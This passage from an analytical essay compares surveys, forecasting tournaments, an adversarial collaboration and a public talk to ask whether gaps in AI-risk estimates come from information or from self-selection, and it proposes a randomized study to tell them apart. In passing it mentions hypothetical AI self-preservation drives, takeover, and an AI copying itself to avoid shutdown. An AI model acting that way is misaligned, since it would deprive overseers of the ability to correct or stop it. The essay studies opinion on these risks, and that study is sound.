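The timeline gap and the risk gap may have different explanations, because the same evidence can be more informative about one question than the other. GPT-4's exam results are much more likely if HLMI arrives by 2050 than if it doesn't, but they are about equally likely whether HLMI, once it exists, turns out well or badly.

Suppose researchers give HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. Their overall risk from HLMI arriving by that date is 2%. A risk-focused group that gives 60% and 21% has an overall risk of about 13%. If the researchers see the new models and fully accept the other group's timeline, their overall risk rises to 3%. The two groups' overall risk estimates still differ by about ten percentage points, down from about eleven.

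That remaining gap could come from selection, as the steady survey answers suggest, or from information that 2023 didn't supply. If safety specialists know something about how hard it is to control very capable systems, a well-behaved chatbot wouldn't have revealed it. Some of the evidence may also have raised risk estimates while some lowered them. A researcher might have treated the speed of progress as evidence of danger, with a factor of 1.5, and the ease of steering ChatGPT as evidence of safety, with a factor of two-thirds. These factors cancel, so the researcher's survey answer would still be 5%.

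## Studies that compare informed, uninformed and persuaded people

Some studies give more direct evidence about information and selection than the survey series does. They compare people who know the arguments for AI risk with people who don't, or present the arguments and then ask for estimates again. In these studies, people who knew the arguments were somewhat more worried, but people with firm views hardly changed their estimates when they heard the other side's case, even over several weeks.

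### Researchers who had thought about the risk

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a median risk estimate of 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it, a difference of a factor of about 1.9 in odds. The safety summit attendees' estimate of 25% differs from the researchers' 5% by a factor of 6.3. So even if thinking about the subject caused the whole difference among researchers, the same increase in odds would have to occur almost three times to bring them from 5% to the attendees' estimate.

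The question measured interest better than knowledge. AI Impacts' example for the answer "a lot" was "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", which someone could truthfully choose without having read any safety research. People who had thought little about the subject had at most come across it in a few conversations, so a researcher can arrive at 5% without having studied the arguments.

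The survey's appendix also compares the two groups on the five-outcome question, but its figures contradict each other:

| | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |

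If 71% of a group gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes are inconsistent in the same way. The shares also don't fit the whole sample. They imply that about 1,000 people in these two groups gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave it 10% or more, which would leave fewer than 30 among the other 970. The 71% is probably a mistake, and the 9% and 5% from the direct extinction questions are safer to rely on. The anonymised data are online, so anyone could check this.

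Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that thinking about the risk raises people's estimates. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers put the risk at 15% and the other 80 put it at 5%. Fifteen of the first group read up on the subject because it worries them, 20 of the second group do so out of curiosity, and nobody changes their mind. The 35 readers then average about 9% and the other 65 about 6%. A survey would find the same averages if all 100 had started at 6% and reading had raised the readers to 9%. A researcher's job could also lead them both to think about the risk and to give a higher estimate, for example if people who train large language models hear more about the risk and are more impressed by the models.

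### Knowing the concepts of AI safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring knowledge by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew particular concepts. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about a tenth replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) But not knowing a technical term may mean little, since 43% in the same survey had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning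 theory.

Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks.

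These clusters are correlations between answers to different statements, so they don't mean that respondents split into two opposing groups. The average answer on whether AIs will be mere tools was close to neutral, and 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Among respondents who were at least fairly familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

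That is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The few safety researchers in the sample could produce much of this weak correlation, because they know the concepts and are worried about the risks. Most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship. A comparison among academics alone would avoid this problem.

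People can also hold the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half of respondents (51%) expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is a large part of the concept.

Field based the survey's statements on interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to about 100 AI experts in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk and asked the experts what they thought. Field used the language model Claude to pick out the objections in 42 of the transcripts, and turned the main ones into statements for respondents to agree or disagree with.

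Interviews like these can help separate researchers who have never heard an argument from those who have heard it and disagree. Some objections, such as that AGI is too far away to worry about, depend on timelines, so the events of the next year could have changed them. Others, such as that people can always switch an AI off, are about the danger itself. But someone who thinks of an objection during an interview might drop it after a month of reading, and without a comparison group the interviews can't show how the arguments affected anyone's estimate. According to Field, Gates also found that researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Some of them may have seen the case for AI risk only in a form they were inclined to dismiss.

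Field's survey also included a small experiment. It randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. One was an argument by Stuart Russell about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, and another was a vivid near-future scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. A third, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the readings had no clear effect.

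Random assignment is the right way to separate the effect of learning from that of earlier worry, because worried people can't choose the alarming text. However, only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, and each reading took less than five minutes. A study of this size could detect only a large change in people's views.

### Four months of debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much more time. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts make forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams, and as Hadshar explains, the rules rewarded them both for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Grace and colleagues list these median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

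| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' odds were about eight times the superforecasters', but the intervals are wide, so the exact ratio is very uncertain. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments.

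If the superforecasters had disagreed with the experts only because they didn't know an argument that the experts knew, hearing it should have moved them towards the experts. But they may not have had it explained well or had time to absorb it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote Scott Alexander's suspicion, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that many participants were new to the subject and couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also debating a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022", having spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed.

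The tournament also provides only indirect evidence about machine learning researchers. Superforecasters are generalists, so their reasons for disagreeing with AI experts may differ from researchers' reasons for disagreeing with safety specialists.

If either the experts or the superforecasters had known more about the near future, their short-range forecasts should have been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, though this could hide a difference on AI. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025, so the experts' forecast was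 five years too late and the superforecasters' was ten years too late.

### Eight weeks between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned participants, so this group overlapped heavily with the risk-focused communities.

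Lack of exposure is a poor explanation for what followed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked sceptics to read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on the importance of AI, and most sceptics attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Participants also had regular calls with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views and did so well.

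They forecast the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation that lasts at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the one in the researchers' survey because it leaves out futures in which a large human population survives but loses control.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
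| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The ratio of the concerned group's median odds to the sceptics' fell from about 330 to about 210, or from 8.4 doublings to 7.7. The sceptics didn't clearly become more worried, since their median rose while their mean fell.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but most didn't attribute the change to the debate. Three cited the response of governments and the public after GPT-4's release. One better understood how often other species had survived the arrival of humans, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

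The three people who mentioned the public response may help explain why researchers' risk estimates stayed level in 2023. GPT-4 may have made dangerous AI seem closer, while the alarm about it made a competent response seem more likely. Three people can't show that researchers reasoned this way, but they show that the same events could lower a well-informed person's estimate.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects can also end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such projects, only about 34% reported a change in beliefs, while 41% gave more complicated answers. The organisers of the AI project also chose participants who strongly disagreed, and these participants may be harder to persuade than a typical researcher.

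The participants' main task was to find cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their estimates, that would resolve by 2030. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

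A small figure is partly unavoidable, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that facts won't settle the dispute. A person's current estimate should be the average of the estimates she would give after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. In one illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic at 1% would move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 0.41% if it didn't, which gives a weighted average of 1%. If both sides think an event equally likely, and the concerned side would remain more worried either way, they should expect the gap to stay the same on average, though a surprising answer could still close much of it.

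The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics' best cruxes concerned new lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power, while the concerned group's were mostly about progress in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but would respond to demonstrations. A sceptic could therefore know every argument and remain unpersuaded because the evidence that would change her mind didn't exist yet.

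The groups barely disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. They gave fairly similar chances to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including mass death and widespread misery, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

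Much of the remaining disagreement seems to have come from general assumptions. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans arrived and put more trust in arguments with several steps. These habits of mind could well influence who joins a risk-focused community, as the selection explanation requires. But people could also learn them after joining, and the project didn't follow anyone from before they joined. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but the organisers had no personality data.

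### An evening at Harvard

People who haven't yet formed a view may be easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

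About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer. The changes depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
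|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who had heard least beforehand changed their answers most, which is what we would expect if the talk gave people information. But the study had no control group, and some people may have raised their answers because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to. People also answered the familiarity question after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much they thought they had known.

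Even if the effect was real, it was modest. A 12-point rise from 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The same change in odds would take a researcher from 5% to about 8%.

Selection had a much larger effect than the talk. In 2023, AI researchers' mean answer to the original version of the question was 16.2%. The Harvard audience's mean before the talk corresponds to odds more than five times as high, whereas the talk raised the audience's odds by a factor of about 1.3. Even newcomers had chosen to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and they were already worried when they arrived. Prior familiarity had no significant relationship with people's first answers.

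Some of the difference from the researchers must come from the changed wording, the bands and more than two years of AI progress. But another question gave a similar result. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey with the same wording, and 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll.

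So an audience can be both highly worried and fairly uninformed, which is a small example of the selection explanation. Researchers who join safety organisations may not do so for the same reason, since only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers, and attending a free lecture is a much smaller step than changing career.

### A study that could separate the explanations

None of these studies follows machine learning researchers from before they know the arguments until after some have moved into safety work. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly, but it doesn't randomly assign arguments to them or track such moves.

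A better study would recruit researchers who had thought little about AI risk, probably new PhD students, since most established researchers have now encountered the subject. The organisers would ask for their timelines and risk estimates, using the AI Impacts wording, and measure traits such as how much they trust long chains of reasoning. They would then randomly assign each participant to one of three equally long courses of reading and discussion: the best case for serious risk, the best case against it, or an unrelated topic. Participants would answer the questions again after a month and then every year, and the organisers would record who went to work on safety.

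The two explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | If information causes the gap | If selection causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People who studied the case for risk, against those who studied something unrelated | Higher risk estimates, which last | Little lasting difference |
| Future safety workers, against everyone else, at the start | Similar estimates | Higher estimates already |
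| Future safety workers, before and after they join | Estimates rise as they learn | Estimates change no more than other people's |

Even a mixed result would show roughly how much each cause contributes. The organisers should also give people who already work on safety the case against serious risk, since they may be the ones who lack information.

The experiment is feasible. In 2023, 38% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 48%, the experiment would need about 400 people in each of its three groups, or 1,200 in all. That is less than half the number who answered the AI Impacts survey that year.

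Tracking careers is harder. If 2% of those 1,200 people moved into safety work, the study would have only 24 career changers to compare with the rest, so it would need many more participants or many more years. It would also have to keep uninterested people answering, perhaps by paying them, or the panel would gradually become another self-selected group. And if someone's estimates rose after they joined a safety organisation, the cause could be agreement with new colleagues as well as learning. Randomly assigning the reading can't rule that out.
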